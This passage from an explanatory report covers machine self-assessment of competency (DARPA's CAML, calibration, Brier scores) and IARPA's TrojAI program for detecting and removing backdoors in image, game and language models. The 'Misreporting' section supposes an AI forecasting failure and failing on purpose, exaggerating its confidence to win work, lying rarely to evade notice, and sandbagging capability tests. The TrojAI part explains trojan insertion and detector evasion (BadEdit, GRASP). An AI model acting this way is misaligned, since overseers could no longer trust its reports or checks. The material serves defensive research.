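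The index can also reveal that a task has become easier. If the robot predicted many craters and sees none, that is surprising too, and the new assessment may justify giving the robot more autonomy. But the robot monitors only quantities its designers chose, so an index based on craters and dust won't detect a failing battery.

### Learning which conditions precede failure

A system also needs to learn how its performance varies with conditions, because the familiarity of a condition does not reliably indicate whether it is dangerous.

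BAE Systems built MindfuL with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to monitor another machine-learning system from outside. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes how BAE applied it to a neural network that estimates the distance to obstacles for a simulated car. The software uses a statistical method best known for sorting documents into topics. Here the topics are conditions, such as darkness, that tend to occur with particular kinds of behavior and levels of accuracy. Separate models then use these conditions to predict how accurate the network will be and which strategy it will use.

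In this work, a strategy is a group of similar activation patterns inside the network. Suppose the network used strategy 1 in the dark and strategy 8 only in sunshine during training. If strategy 8 appears at night, the network is probably processing the image incorrectly. The software can warn of this before anyone knows whether the distance estimate was wrong.

To learn from failures, a system needs to know when it failed, and people can't check every image from a robot in the field. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) proposes detecting failures by comparing sensors with each other and with earlier measurements. For example, if the camera software places a wall three meters away and a laser scanner places it at one and a half, at least one is wrong. After many such cases, the robot can learn which kinds of image tend to precede an error, without human labels. However, if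 both sensors see through a glass door, their measurements agree and the robot can't learn from the error.

A robot that can predict its own errors can plan routes to avoid them. Suppose a short corridor takes 60 seconds, but glare gives the robot a 30 percent chance of getting stuck, and a rescue adds 300 seconds. The expected time is 60 + 0.3 × 300 = 150 seconds. A longer corridor that takes 100 seconds, with a 2 percent chance of getting stuck, has an expected time of 106 seconds and is the better choice. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) describes a planner that learns such differences for each part of a map. The paper reports over 80 percent fewer navigation failures than with the best earlier competence-aware planners, which did not use predicted perception errors.

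### Forecasting the outcome of a plan

Before carrying out a plan, the University of Colorado's robots assess it by simulating it many times in a model of their surroundings. Chance events vary between runs, so the simulations produce a distribution of outcomes. A person specifies the minimum acceptable outcome, such as reaching the goal within 100 seconds.

The robot's confidence score depends on how often the simulated runs meet this standard and on how far they exceed or miss it. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, multiply each outcome's distance from the threshold by its probability. They add up the results separately for good outcomes (U) and bad ones (L), and put the ratio U/L through an S-shaped function. As printed, the formula can't give a score below 0.5, since U/L is never negative, yet the researchers use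 labels for scores down to 0. They presumably took the logarithm of the ratio first, in which case the score simplifies to

confidence = U / (U + L)

Suppose 80 of 100 simulated runs finish 10 seconds early and 20 finish 60 seconds late. Ignoring a small constant that the researchers add to the good outcomes, U = 0.8 × 10 = 8 and L = 0.2 × 60 = 12. The confidence is 8/20 = 0.4, which the robot displays as "fair confidence", even though it finished in time in 80 percent of the runs. The score penalizes rare but large failures, which may be what a cautious user wants, but a user who takes 0.4 for the chance of success would underestimate it by half. Israelsen and colleagues stress that machine self-confidence is generally different from the probability of success.

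In their 2023 study, Conlon and colleagues tested the forecasts on a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three goals while avoiding craters. It made 100 attempts in each condition. When the map was correct, a robot that chose its goal by forecast made significantly more deliveries than one that chose at random, and reassessing on the way made no further difference. When the researchers moved the obstacles after ten steps without updating the map, the robot that reassessed after surprises did significantly better than the other two.

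The test favored the method because the robot's model was a copy of the simulated world that lacked only the new obstacles. Later the team ran ten demonstrations with a physical robot and put a cardboard box in its path. The robot stopped, its confidence fell to "very bad", and a supervisor steered it around the box, then handed back control. The box had printed tags that the camera could recognize. Without them, the robot would also have had to identify the object before it could forecast anything.

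A forecast can also be right for the wrong reason. Israelsen and colleagues describe a case where a robot correctly forecast a poor result, but only because its planning software had not finished searching for a good route. A user who saw only the forecast might conclude the road was too difficult. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend a second score that compares the robot's planner with a slower, trusted one.

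The two Colorado papers on these forecasts, from 2023 and 2024 by Israelsen's and Conlon's teams, acknowledge support from the same DARPA contract without naming the program it belonged to.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it assigns a given probability happen that often. Suppose a system rates each of 100 missions as 80 percent likely to succeed. If 60 succeed, the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If 95 succeed, it is underconfident by 15 points, and its users might have done work they could have left to the machine.

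Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 60 of 100 missions succeed, a system that gives each one a 60 percent chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which missions to cancel. Another system might give 50 of the missions a 90 percent chance and the other 50 a 30 percent chance. If 45 of the first group and 15 of the second succeed, this system is equally well calibrated, and it also separates the promising missions from the poor ones.

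The Brier score takes both qualities into account. It is the average squared difference between each mission's forecast and its result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better.

| Forecasts for the 100 missions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% for every mission | 0.28 |
| 60% for every mission | 0.24 |
| 90% for half, 30% for the other half | 0.15 |

Israelsen and colleagues add that the score does not measure how well the system does its task, so a robot that always fails and always forecasts failure gets a perfect score of 0.

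DARPA asked the program's teams to specify metrics for four aspects of competency assessment. Coverage is whether the system has identified everything that influences its competency, and correctness is whether it knows the effect of each influence. Fidelity is the accuracy of its predicted competency levels, which could be measured with the Brier score, for example. Reliability is whether the system then maintains the level it stated.

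### BAE Systems' results

BAE Systems published figures for the first three. Its researchers generated 80,000 simulated images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the distance-estimating network on half of them. An obstacle within 8 meters required the car to maneuver. Planer and Sierchio, who work for the company and acknowledge funding from the program, report these results for its second year:

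| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 95% |
| Correctness, predicting a single strategy | 90% |
| Correctness, predicting a distribution of strategies | 100% |
| Fidelity, using a simple summary of conditions | 80% |
| Fidelity, using the full set of learned conditions | 99% |

The increase in fidelity suggests that a short statement such as "it is dark" omits much of what determines the network's accuracy. The most complicated description produced the most accurate assessment, which is a problem because the program was meant to produce statements people can understand quickly.

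The perfect correctness score is less impressive than it looks, because predicting a distribution of likely strategies is easier than predicting a single one. Planer and Sierchio also don't explain how they converted the Brier score, in which lower is better, into a percentage. High coverage is easier to achieve in a simulator, where researchers control the weather and the light, than on a road, where nobody has a complete list of what might matter. For reliability, Planer and Sierchio describe how the software would recommend an alternative when the network is likely to miss a requirement, but they give no result.

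These figures are the company's own. An earlier announcement, BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020), contains sample statements that illustrate the intended output and are not test results. One recommends manual override because the system is only 80 percent accurate in rain. UT Austin's announcement of its project also describes only plans.

There appears to be no public evaluation of the program as a whole. DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), a notice from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, restates the program's aims. DARPA's *CAML*, the program's official page, marks it as complete but gives no results. Outsiders therefore can't compare the teams or tell whether their methods worked on military platforms.

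### How people use the reports

A calibrated report is useful only if it leads people to better decisions. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this with 155 people recruited online. The paper lists no funder, so it may not be part of the program, but it uses the same kind of outcome forecast.

Participants guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters and debris. They could let it drive, steer it themselves or abandon the mission. They lost five bonus points for failing, three for giving up and a tenth of a point for each step of manual driving. In some tasks the robot displayed no report. In others, one group saw reports based on 100 simulated runs, while another saw reports the researchers had chosen at random. Nobody told the participants which kind they were getting.

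Teams failed significantly less often with genuine reports than with none. Part of the reduction may have come from participants giving up, since they also abandoned more missions when they saw a report. That is sensible only if the missions would have failed. The small increases in participants' stated trust in the robot were not statistically significant.

Operators' behavior changed more than their stated trust. They steered more when the robot reported low confidence and let it drive more when it reported high confidence. But they tended to follow both accurate and inaccurate reports. Because the tasks were short, they had little chance to discover that a robot's reports were worthless, and a supervisor of a new system may have the same problem.

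Israelsen and colleagues describe a related experiment in which 255 people decided whether to authorize or cancel deliveries by a robot that had to evade a pursuer. Participants who saw both the outcome forecast and the score for the planner's quality completed more deliveries than the other groups.

### Misreporting

People's readiness to follow a report matters for alignment, because oversight of a capable AI system may depend partly on its reports about itself. A supervisor can use an honest report of low confidence to decide where to look, but a false report of high confidence can lead the supervisor to look elsewhere, which may be worse than having no report.

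A robot can misreport its competency without any intent to deceive. Israelsen and colleagues warn that most of the data for a robot's self-assessment come from its own model of the task. If the model is wrong, the plan and the confidence in it can both be wrong. They conclude that a machine can "only detect whatever it is designed to look for". They also note that an agent could exploit loopholes in the standards people use to judge its competency, and they call for independent checks of forecasts against actual performance.

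Training with the Brier score seems to offer a remedy, since it rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of success is p and the system reports q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The expected score is lowest when q = p, so the system can't improve it by exaggerating. But this assumes that the system can change only its report. A system that also controls its own performance could forecast failure, fail on purpose and get a perfect score. And if people assign more work to systems that report high confidence, a system trained to obtain work has a reason to exaggerate.

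A good record also offers little protection against a rare, deliberate lie. Suppose a system gives honest forecasts for 9,999 missions, then reports 99 percent confidence that it will succeed in one it is certain to fail. The false report adds 0.99²/10,000, or about 0.0001, to its average Brier score. Nobody would notice such a small change, so a deceptively aligned model could get away with lying this rarely.

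The way a system produces its report therefore matters as much as its past accuracy. The Colorado robots calculate their confidence with a fixed formula, and MindfuL is separate from the network it assesses. Both methods can still make mistakes, but the assessed system can't easily skew the result. A language model's written estimate of its chance of fixing a software bug comes from the same training as the attempted repair. Researchers can test the model's calibration by recording each estimate before the attempt and checking the repair afterwards. They could also train a separate predictor on the model's past successes and failures, and investigate cases where the two forecasts differ.

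### From estimates to guarantees

Calibrated forecasts of a model's success can become miscalibrated when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a model succeeds at 95 percent of easy tasks and 35 percent of hard ones. If three quarters of the test tasks are easy, it succeeds 80 percent of the time, and a forecast of 80 percent for every task is calibrated. If three quarters of the tasks in actual use are hard, the success rate drops to 50 percent, and the same forecast is 30 percentage points too high.

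DARPA's AI Quantified program seeks mathematical guarantees about what a model can do. In this example, the highest success rate anyone could guarantee for every mix of easy and hard tasks is 35 percent. To guarantee more, engineers would have to limit the share of hard tasks, which requires a definition of "hard" that they can apply before the model attempts a task.

Guarantees of what a model cannot do would be even more valuable for safety. One successful attempt proves that a model can do a dangerous task, but however many attempts fail, the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have held back. The model's own report that it lacks the ability can't settle the question, because a model that was holding back could give the same report.

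## TrojAI: finding hidden backdoors in finished models

TrojAI was an IARPA program on detecting trojans, hidden behaviors that an attacker can activate with a trigger. A good record is some evidence that the systems in Competency-Aware Machine Learning will succeed again, because they fail when a task is hard or the conditions are unfamiliar. But a trojaned model can have an excellent record until an attacker uses the trigger.

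IARPA presented the program to possible bidders in February 2019 and began work in 2020. In 2022 it extended the program to cover more kinds of AI and to remove trojans as well as detect them. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the tests and results. Government staff, evaluation teams and performers each wrote parts of it, so some of its figures are evaluators' findings and others are performers' claims.

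### How a trojan gets into a model

NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* gives the example of a network that reads traffic signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels each one "speed limit sign." The network still learns to recognize ordinary stop signs, but it also learns to classify stop signs with yellow squares as speed limit signs. Tests on ordinary photographs won't reveal this, and the attacker can later trigger the error by putting a yellow sticker on a real stop sign.

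In text, the trigger can be a word or phrase. The TrojAI evaluators trained language models to answer questions normally, but to continue with an advertisement for an invented product whenever a certain phrase appeared in the question. The models also generated new advertisements to suit questions they had not seen in training.

IARPA (2024) notes that a trigger can be something that occurs naturally in the world but is present only when the attacker wants it to be. It gives the example of a network that distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

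Many of the triggers in the tests worked only under narrow conditions. In some image models, a colored polygon changed the answer only on one class of object, only in one part of the picture, or only if it was red. The evaluators taught the network the exact condition by also showing it correctly labeled images with the polygon on other objects, so somebody who stamps the right polygon on the wrong object sees nothing unusual. Other triggers changed the whole picture, as a sepia filter does. In object detection, where a network draws a box around each object it finds, a trigger could make the network miss one zebra but still find the rest of the herd.

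The evaluators also put trojans in reinforcement learning agents. In one game, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The evaluators changed the reward so that whenever five lava squares in the agent's view formed a cross, the agent was rewarded for stepping into one of them. Such a cross can occur by chance because the lava is placed randomly, so an attacker would not need to tamper with the agent's sensors.

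### Why IARPA inspected the model and not its training data

Defenders could instead search the training data for poisoned examples, but many organizations buy a model from a vendor or download one from a public repository and never see its data. An attacker can also download a popular model, train it a little further to insert a trojan, and upload it under a similar name. There may not even be a large poisoned dataset to find. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that inserts a trojan by editing a language model's parameters directly, using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts.

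IARPA therefore asked for detectors that take a finished model and estimate whether it contains a trojan. This suits the buyer's situation, but it is hard because the detector has to work without information about what the trigger looks like or what effect it has, and the model may not contain a trojan.

Poor training can also look like a trojan. A network that regularly mistakes one class for another may contain a trojan, or it may simply be bad at its task. Researchers can also fool a network that has no trojan by optimizing a patch against it after training. Inputs altered this way are called adversarial examples, and a detector can easily confuse one with a trigger. The evaluators tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major problem throughout the program.

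### Testing on hidden models

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the tests, and roughly half of them contained trojans. The smallest were networks of a few layers for games and malware detection, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each round of tests covered one kind of task. In most rounds, the evaluators published a training set of models and kept a test set and a holdout set secret. In the first full round, in June 2020, the training set contained 1,000 image classifiers and the other two sets contained 100 each.

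Performers packaged their detectors as self-contained software and uploaded them. NIST ran each one offline on the test set and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit about every 12 hours. If NIST had sent out the test models, researchers could have studied each one by hand, but the program's goal was detectors that work without an expert. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, IARPA Host Challenge to Detect Trojan Attacks Against AI Systems* (2023) reported that the competition was open to anyone who could build a detector, but Reese and colleagues say they had hoped for more participation from other researchers.

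In later rounds the evaluators published fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned example. This made the test more realistic, because a buyer checking a model is unlikely to have hundreds of similar models already labeled clean or trojaned.

### Scoring a detector

A detector outputs a probability p that a model contains a trojan. The main score was originally the cross-entropy, which is the average over all models of

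−ln(p) if the model contains a trojan
−ln(1 − p) if it is clean

Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693, and the target in the early rounds was half of that, about 0.345.

Cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily, so two detectors that classify the same nine of ten models correctly can still score differently if the probabilities they assign differ.

| Confidence in every answer | Penalty for a right answer | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average over ten models |
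|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.692 |

The first detector meets the target, while the second scores no better than one that always answers 0.5. A team from Indiana University had the same problem in the August 2020 round. Its detector ranked models considerably better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times as bad as always answering 0.5.

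Performers responded by spending a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and learned to avoid answers close to 0 or 1. Well-calibrated probabilities are useful to a buyer, but this effort did not help find more trojans. The program eventually switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which depends only on how the detector ranks the models. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two trojaned models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The trojaned model has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

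A detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when trojans are rare. Half of the models in the tests had trojans, but the share is presumably much smaller among models that people download. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 models contain a trojan, and a detector flags 90 percent of the trojaned models and 10 percent of the clean ones. It will flag 9 trojaned models and 999 clean ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms will be correct.

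### Weight analysis

The parameters that multiply the values passing through a network are called weights. Inserting a trojan changes some of them, and weight analysis looks for statistical traces of this change without running the model on any input. A typical detector works as follows:

1. The researchers collect clean and trojaned models similar to the suspect one.
2. For each layer of each model, they calculate summary statistics, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the standard deviation, and a histogram. Many teams add singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.
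3. They train an ordinary classifier to distinguish the clean models from the trojaned ones by these numbers.
4. They calculate the same numbers for the suspect model, and the classifier estimates the probability of a trojan.

The reference models are necessary because nobody knows in advance what a clean network's weights should look like. A largest weight of 2 may be normal in one type of network and highly unusual in another.

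Some trojans should leave a predictable trace in a network's weights. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger is meant to turn every picture into a speed limit sign, the row for speed limit signs has to outweigh the evidence for whatever else is in the picture, so its weights tend to have an unusually large sum. Researchers at the University of California San Diego looked for such outliers with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbor by the whole range. For row sums of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30, Q = (30 − 13)/(30 − 10) = 0.85. If the last sum were 14, Q would be 0.25. Reference models still help to set the threshold, because the natural variation in row sums differs between types of network. The argument applies only to trojans that affect every class of input.

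The order of the units in a layer also makes networks hard to compare. Swapping two units along with all their connections moves many weights without changing the function the network computes, so networks trained from different random starting points don't correspond weight by weight. One group of performers therefore sorted the weights in each layer by size before comparing them. They tested this on models from a separate competition. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* describes that competition, which also had a track for building trojans that evade detection. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

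But sorting made detection worse for TrojAI models that came from the same pretrained model. The AUC for one type of network fell from 1.00 to 0.80. Each weight in one of these networks still corresponded to the weight in the same position in the others, and sorting destroyed that correspondence. A defender who has the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to see what changed, which makes detection much easier. The evaluators trained models from scratch where they could, partly to deny detectors this advantage.

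Weight analysis is usually fast. A detector from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) checked all the models in a reinforcement-learning round in about 10 minutes, though an object-detection round took 34 hours. In ICSI's tests with the same data and trigger, weight analysis became less accurate as the networks got larger. A large network has many weights that hardly affect its performance, so a trojan can consist of many tiny changes that are each within the normal variation. A larger network also yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more reference models to learn which statistics matter, and each of those models takes more computation to train. ICSI cautions that its comparison involved different network designs, which may explain part of the decline.

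Even when weight analysis works, it gives only the probability that a model has a backdoor. It doesn't reveal the trigger, so the buyer cannot directly confirm the result. An attacker who knows which statistics the detector uses can also adjust the weights to make those statistics look normal.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. Several performers built on an earlier method called Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch that turns pictures of anything into one chosen class. The patch consists of a pattern d and a mask m. For every pixel, the mask has a value between 0, which keeps the original picture x, and 1, which replaces it with the pattern:

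altered picture = (1 − m) × x + m × d

The search then minimizes

(average error in classifying the altered pictures as the chosen class) + λ × (size of the mask)

The first term rewards patches that change the network's answer, and the second rewards small patches. The number λ determines how much size matters.

The search starts with some clean pictures and an arbitrary patch. The software calculates how a slight change to each value in the patch would affect the result, adjusts the patch accordingly, and repeats this many times. Training a network works in much the same way, except that here the network stays fixed and the input changes. The software then repeats the search for every other class.

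Making a clean network classify any picture as a speed limit sign should require covering a large part of the picture, but if the network has a trojan, a small yellow square is enough. Suppose the smallest patches that produce each of five classes cover 410, 380, 24, 450 and 395 pixels. The third patch is less than a tenth the size of any other, which suggests that somebody trained a shortcut into the network.

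A network can also acquire such a shortcut by accident, so finding one does not prove that the model has a backdoor. Purdue University researchers developed Ex-Ray to recognize some of these accidental cases. For example, a patch might make a network label horses as deer by producing something the network treats as antlers, a normal difference between the two animals. Ex-Ray finds the internal features that distinguish the two classes and tests whether the patch acts on the same ones. Its developers report that adding it to one existing detector improved the detector's accuracy by 17 to 41 percent.

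Searching is slow, and if a trigger works only on one class of object, the software may have to try every combination of original and target class, which is 380 searches for a network with 20 classes. Purdue's K-Arm method saves time by repeatedly giving a little more computation to whichever class looks most promising, instead of completing the searches one after another. It judges each class by how small its patch is and how fast the patch is shrinking, and it chooses partly at random so that it doesn't abandon the right class too early. In one TrojAI model, the patch for the true target class remained larger than many others until the fifth round of searching. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two older methods.

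The number of possible boxes makes the problem far worse for object detection. In August 2022, the evaluators allowed 10 minutes per model, but existing methods took about 50 hours on average. Purdue's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the classes and boxes that responded most strongly early in the search.

Methods that search for a small trigger mask can miss a trigger such as a sepia filter, which changes every pixel. Some performers therefore searched for triggers in the network's internal features, where a filter may have a simpler form.

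Attackers can also make the search harder. Ordinary trojans usually respond to inputs that are close to the trigger, so a nearly correct patch has some effect and the software can improve it step by step. Indiana University researchers developed an attack called GRASP that changes how the model responds to inputs near the trigger, so that the trojan still works but this kind of search no longer finds it.

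### Searching for words

Text poses a further problem because a search can't change a word gradually. It can make a pixel slightly more yellow, but there is nothing halfway between "mercury" and "thermometer" that a user could type. Trying every combination is also impractical, since BERT, a widely used language network, has a vocabulary of 30,522 words and word pieces, which allows about 28 trillion sequences of three.

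Purdue's PICCOLO and DBS methods let the software work with mixtures of words. A position in the sentence might be 40 percent one word, 35 percent another and 25 percent a third, and the software can change these percentages gradually. But the final answer must be a real word, and a mixture may affect the network in a way no single word does.

DBS deals with this through a setting called temperature. The software keeps a score for each word, divides all the scores by the temperature, and converts the results into percentages. For three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

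| Temperature | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | less than 0.01% |

At a low temperature, the mixture is almost a single word. If the search starts there, it tends to get stuck on a word that is not the trigger. DBS therefore starts with a high temperature and lowers it in stages, so the search can compare many words before settling on one.

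PICCOLO looks for words that are likely to belong to a trigger phrase, without needing to recover the whole phrase. It then tests whether the network reacts unusually strongly to any of those words. Purdue reports an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models.

For large language models, Purdue developed a different method, BAIT, which looks for the trojan's output and doesn't need to find the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to reply with a fixed sentence whenever the trigger is present. Given the first word of that sentence, the model will assign a very high probability to the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each word in the vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model continues with the same words for many unrelated questions. This reasoning assumes a fixed reply, so it applies less clearly to a model that words its triggered reply, such as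 an advertisement, differently each time.

### Results by round

The following table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues give for each family of methods in eight rounds.

| Round | Models in test set | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three language tasks, January 2022 | 420 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
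| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Lava game, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lava game with random layout, August 2023 | 296 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | none given | 1.00 |

Neither weight analysis nor trigger inversion was always better. The two object-detection rounds offer the most informative comparison. The August 2022 round used two types of network and a single dataset, which helps a classifier trained on reference models. In February 2023, the evaluators used several datasets and more types of network, and weight analysis did much worse, while trigger inversion did almost as well as before. The gap also appears in NIST's analysis of the submissions, which found that only the team that included Purdue produced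 detectors that met NIST's usual standard for that round. Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger in later rounds.

SRI International achieved the perfect scores in the lava games by measuring how strongly each part of an agent's view influenced its choice of action. This method is not really trigger inversion, and it needs no knowledge of the trigger. In a clean agent, lava ahead counts against moving forward, but in SRI's example of a trojaned agent this effect was missing. A detector developed for the first lava game reached an AUC of 0.98 on the second without any adjustment.

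The perfect scores for large language models are weaker evidence because 12 test models are too few to measure a modest error rate. If half of them had trojans, a detector that misses one trojan in 20 would still catch all six about three quarters of the time. Luck is an unlikely explanation, though, because with the same split a detector that guessed would rank all 12 correctly only once in 924 attempts. Purdue reports an AUC of 0.98 for BAIT over 125 models, most of which Purdue had trained itself.

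The trojans in this round were also easy to find, because the trigger phrases had appeared so often while the trojans were being inserted that the models memorized them. For example, a model given the word "mercury" would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. The evaluators later switched to less rigid behaviors such as the advertisements. Reese and colleagues consider detecting trojans in today's large language models an unsolved problem.

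### Overfitting and transfer

NIST warns on the leaderboard that a detector's cross-entropy score applies only to the dataset it was tested on and does not measure the detector's general quality. The evaluators examined this by rerunning detectors on other sets of models.

The evaluators first compared each detector's scores on the training, test and holdout sets of the February 2021 image round. Some detectors had overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training models. Three early submissions from the team that included Purdue did very well on the training set and poorly on the other two. The team's next submission did worse on the training set but improved enough on the others to beat the round's performance target. The evaluators found no sign that teams had learned the hidden test set through repeated submissions, since test scores were not much better than holdout scores.

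Detectors had more trouble with models from other rounds, even when the task was still image classification. The evaluators took detectors from the rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. The Purdue team's detectors generalized more broadly with each round. The evaluators wanted to include a later round, but a software library had changed and the old detectors could no longer open the new models, which is also a practical problem for a buyer.

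Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works for one kind of AI often fails for another, and that teams had to do considerable work each time they moved to a new domain. For example, one type of weight analysis that SRI used reached an AUC of 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on networks that detect malicious PDF files, but only 0.51 on the object detectors of February 2023, which is no better than guessing.

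NIST also studied which properties of a model make its trojan hard to detect. For each of the better detectors, the researchers trained a simple decision tree to predict from a model's recorded properties whether the detector would classify it correctly. In the image round of September 2022, detectors were right about 87 percent of the time for networks with more than 15 classes and 76 percent for those with fewer. Trojans were easier to detect when a trigger was a filter, which changes the whole picture. When none of the triggers was a filter, accuracy on trojaned models was more than 20 percentage points lower. Some weaknesses were specific to one team. For example, Indiana University's detectors correctly classified 95 percent of the networks of one type but 67 percent of those of another.

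These patterns are tentative. In February 2021, trojans were harder to find in less accurate networks, but in September 2022 they were harder to find in more accurate ones. The earlier round had about 900 million possible combinations of properties, and NIST had only about 300 models to analyze. Results also depend on the detectors' settings. Trigger inversion often needs careful tuning before it finds a meaningful pattern, so a method that works for its developers may do worse when someone else applies it to an unfamiliar model.

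The methods fail in different circumstances, so researchers have proposed combining them. ICSI suggests pooling the predictions of several classifiers. Indiana University researchers propose running fast weight analysis on every model and slow trigger inversion only on those it flags, which could also supply the missing trigger as evidence. In the earlier example of 10,000 models with 10 trojans, the first detector flagged 9 trojaned models and 999 clean ones. If a second detector has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first, about 8 trojaned models and 100 clean ones remain. The share of correct alarms rises from under 1 percent to about 7 percent, but one more trojan is missed. The gain would be smaller if the detectors tended to make the same mistakes, for example if both flagged clean networks that contain accidental shortcuts.

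## TrojAI: removing backdoors, accidental triggers and large language models

A buyer can discard a model that a detector flags, but that is wasteful if the alarm is false and impractical if there is no replacement. The TrojAI teams therefore also worked on mitigation, which means stopping a trojan from working while keeping the model useful. Defenders can reject suspicious inputs, clean every input before it reaches the model, or correct the model itself.

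### Rejecting, cleaning and correcting

To reject inputs that contain triggers, a defender needs a way to detect them. Peraton, one of the program's contractors, made small changes to clean inputs and recorded statistics on how the model's outputs changed. In operation, its software calculates the same statistics for each new input and rejects the input if they differ too much from the recorded ones. Researchers at Boston University randomly switched off parts of the network and measured how far its confidence fell. They expected a smaller fall when a trigger determined the answer.

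SRI International trained a second network that compares the model's internal activity on a new image with its activity on 300 reference images. One version rejects suspicious images. Another adjusts the internal activity so that the model gives the right answer despite the trigger.

Cleaning requires no such decision. Boston University blurred every image because many triggers consist of sharp edges and fine detail. Blurring would probably not remove a trigger such as a sepia filter, which has neither.

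The usual ways to correct the model are to train it further on clean examples or to prune it by deleting units that seem to be involved in the trojan. Peraton and Indiana University developed a more drastic method, Selective Amnesia. They first train the network on clean examples with random labels until it can no longer do its proper task or respond to the trigger as the trojan intended. They then retrain it on the task with a small set of correctly labeled examples. None of these contains the trigger, so the trojan should not return.

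SRI built Tele-LoRA, a small network with 30,000 parameters. It takes a language model's internal activity on harmless sentences and calculates a correction to the model's weights. SRI trained Tele-LoRA on language models with known trojans.

### How much of the trojan remained

The evaluators scored mitigation with a number they called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates (how often the trigger works) before and after mitigation, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after. If mitigation cuts the attack success rate from 100 to 20 percent and accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so only lost accuracy lowers fidelity.

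Reese and colleagues give these results for models that recognize traffic signs:

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of trojaned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| SRI, rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| SRI, adjusting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

They also print 0.97 for the last entry, but 0.94 fits the other numbers in the row if fidelity is an average over equal numbers of trojaned and clean models. On the same assumption, pruning did hardly better than a tool that left every model alone, which would score 0 on the trojaned models and 1 on the clean ones, or 0.5 overall.

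Removing backdoors from language models was much harder. The evaluators measured these models' ordinary ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. The best entry on the leaderboard reached a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66 percent of the time. Another entry reduced attack success to 41 percent, the lowest on the list, but its models scored only 25 percent on MMLU, the same as guessing on questions with four options. No team both kept the models useful and stopped most of the attacks.

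Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because defenders can't be certain that nothing is left. Most methods rely on heuristics that an attacker can learn and work around. They also need clean examples, which are expensive in fields such as medical imaging. In a separate test of SRI's method, using reference images from a different source raised the attack success rate after mitigation from 18 to 29 percent. Adding five trojaned images to 295 clean ones raised it to 26 percent.

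A buyer who doesn't know the trigger also can't calculate fidelity, because that requires measuring how often the attack still succeeds. The evaluators could measure this because they had the triggers. A mathematical guarantee would solve this problem. Researchers have proposed some that rely on adding noise during training, but Reese and colleagues list provable removal as a task for future research.

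### Accidental triggers in image models

Models that nobody has tampered with can also have weaknesses that work much like triggers. Suppose a network learns to recognize schools in aerial photographs partly by their soccer fields. It may then classify a military base with a soccer field as a school, and an adversary who discovers this could hide a base by building a soccer field on it. The program called such weaknesses natural trojans, although evaluators at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory preferred "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent.

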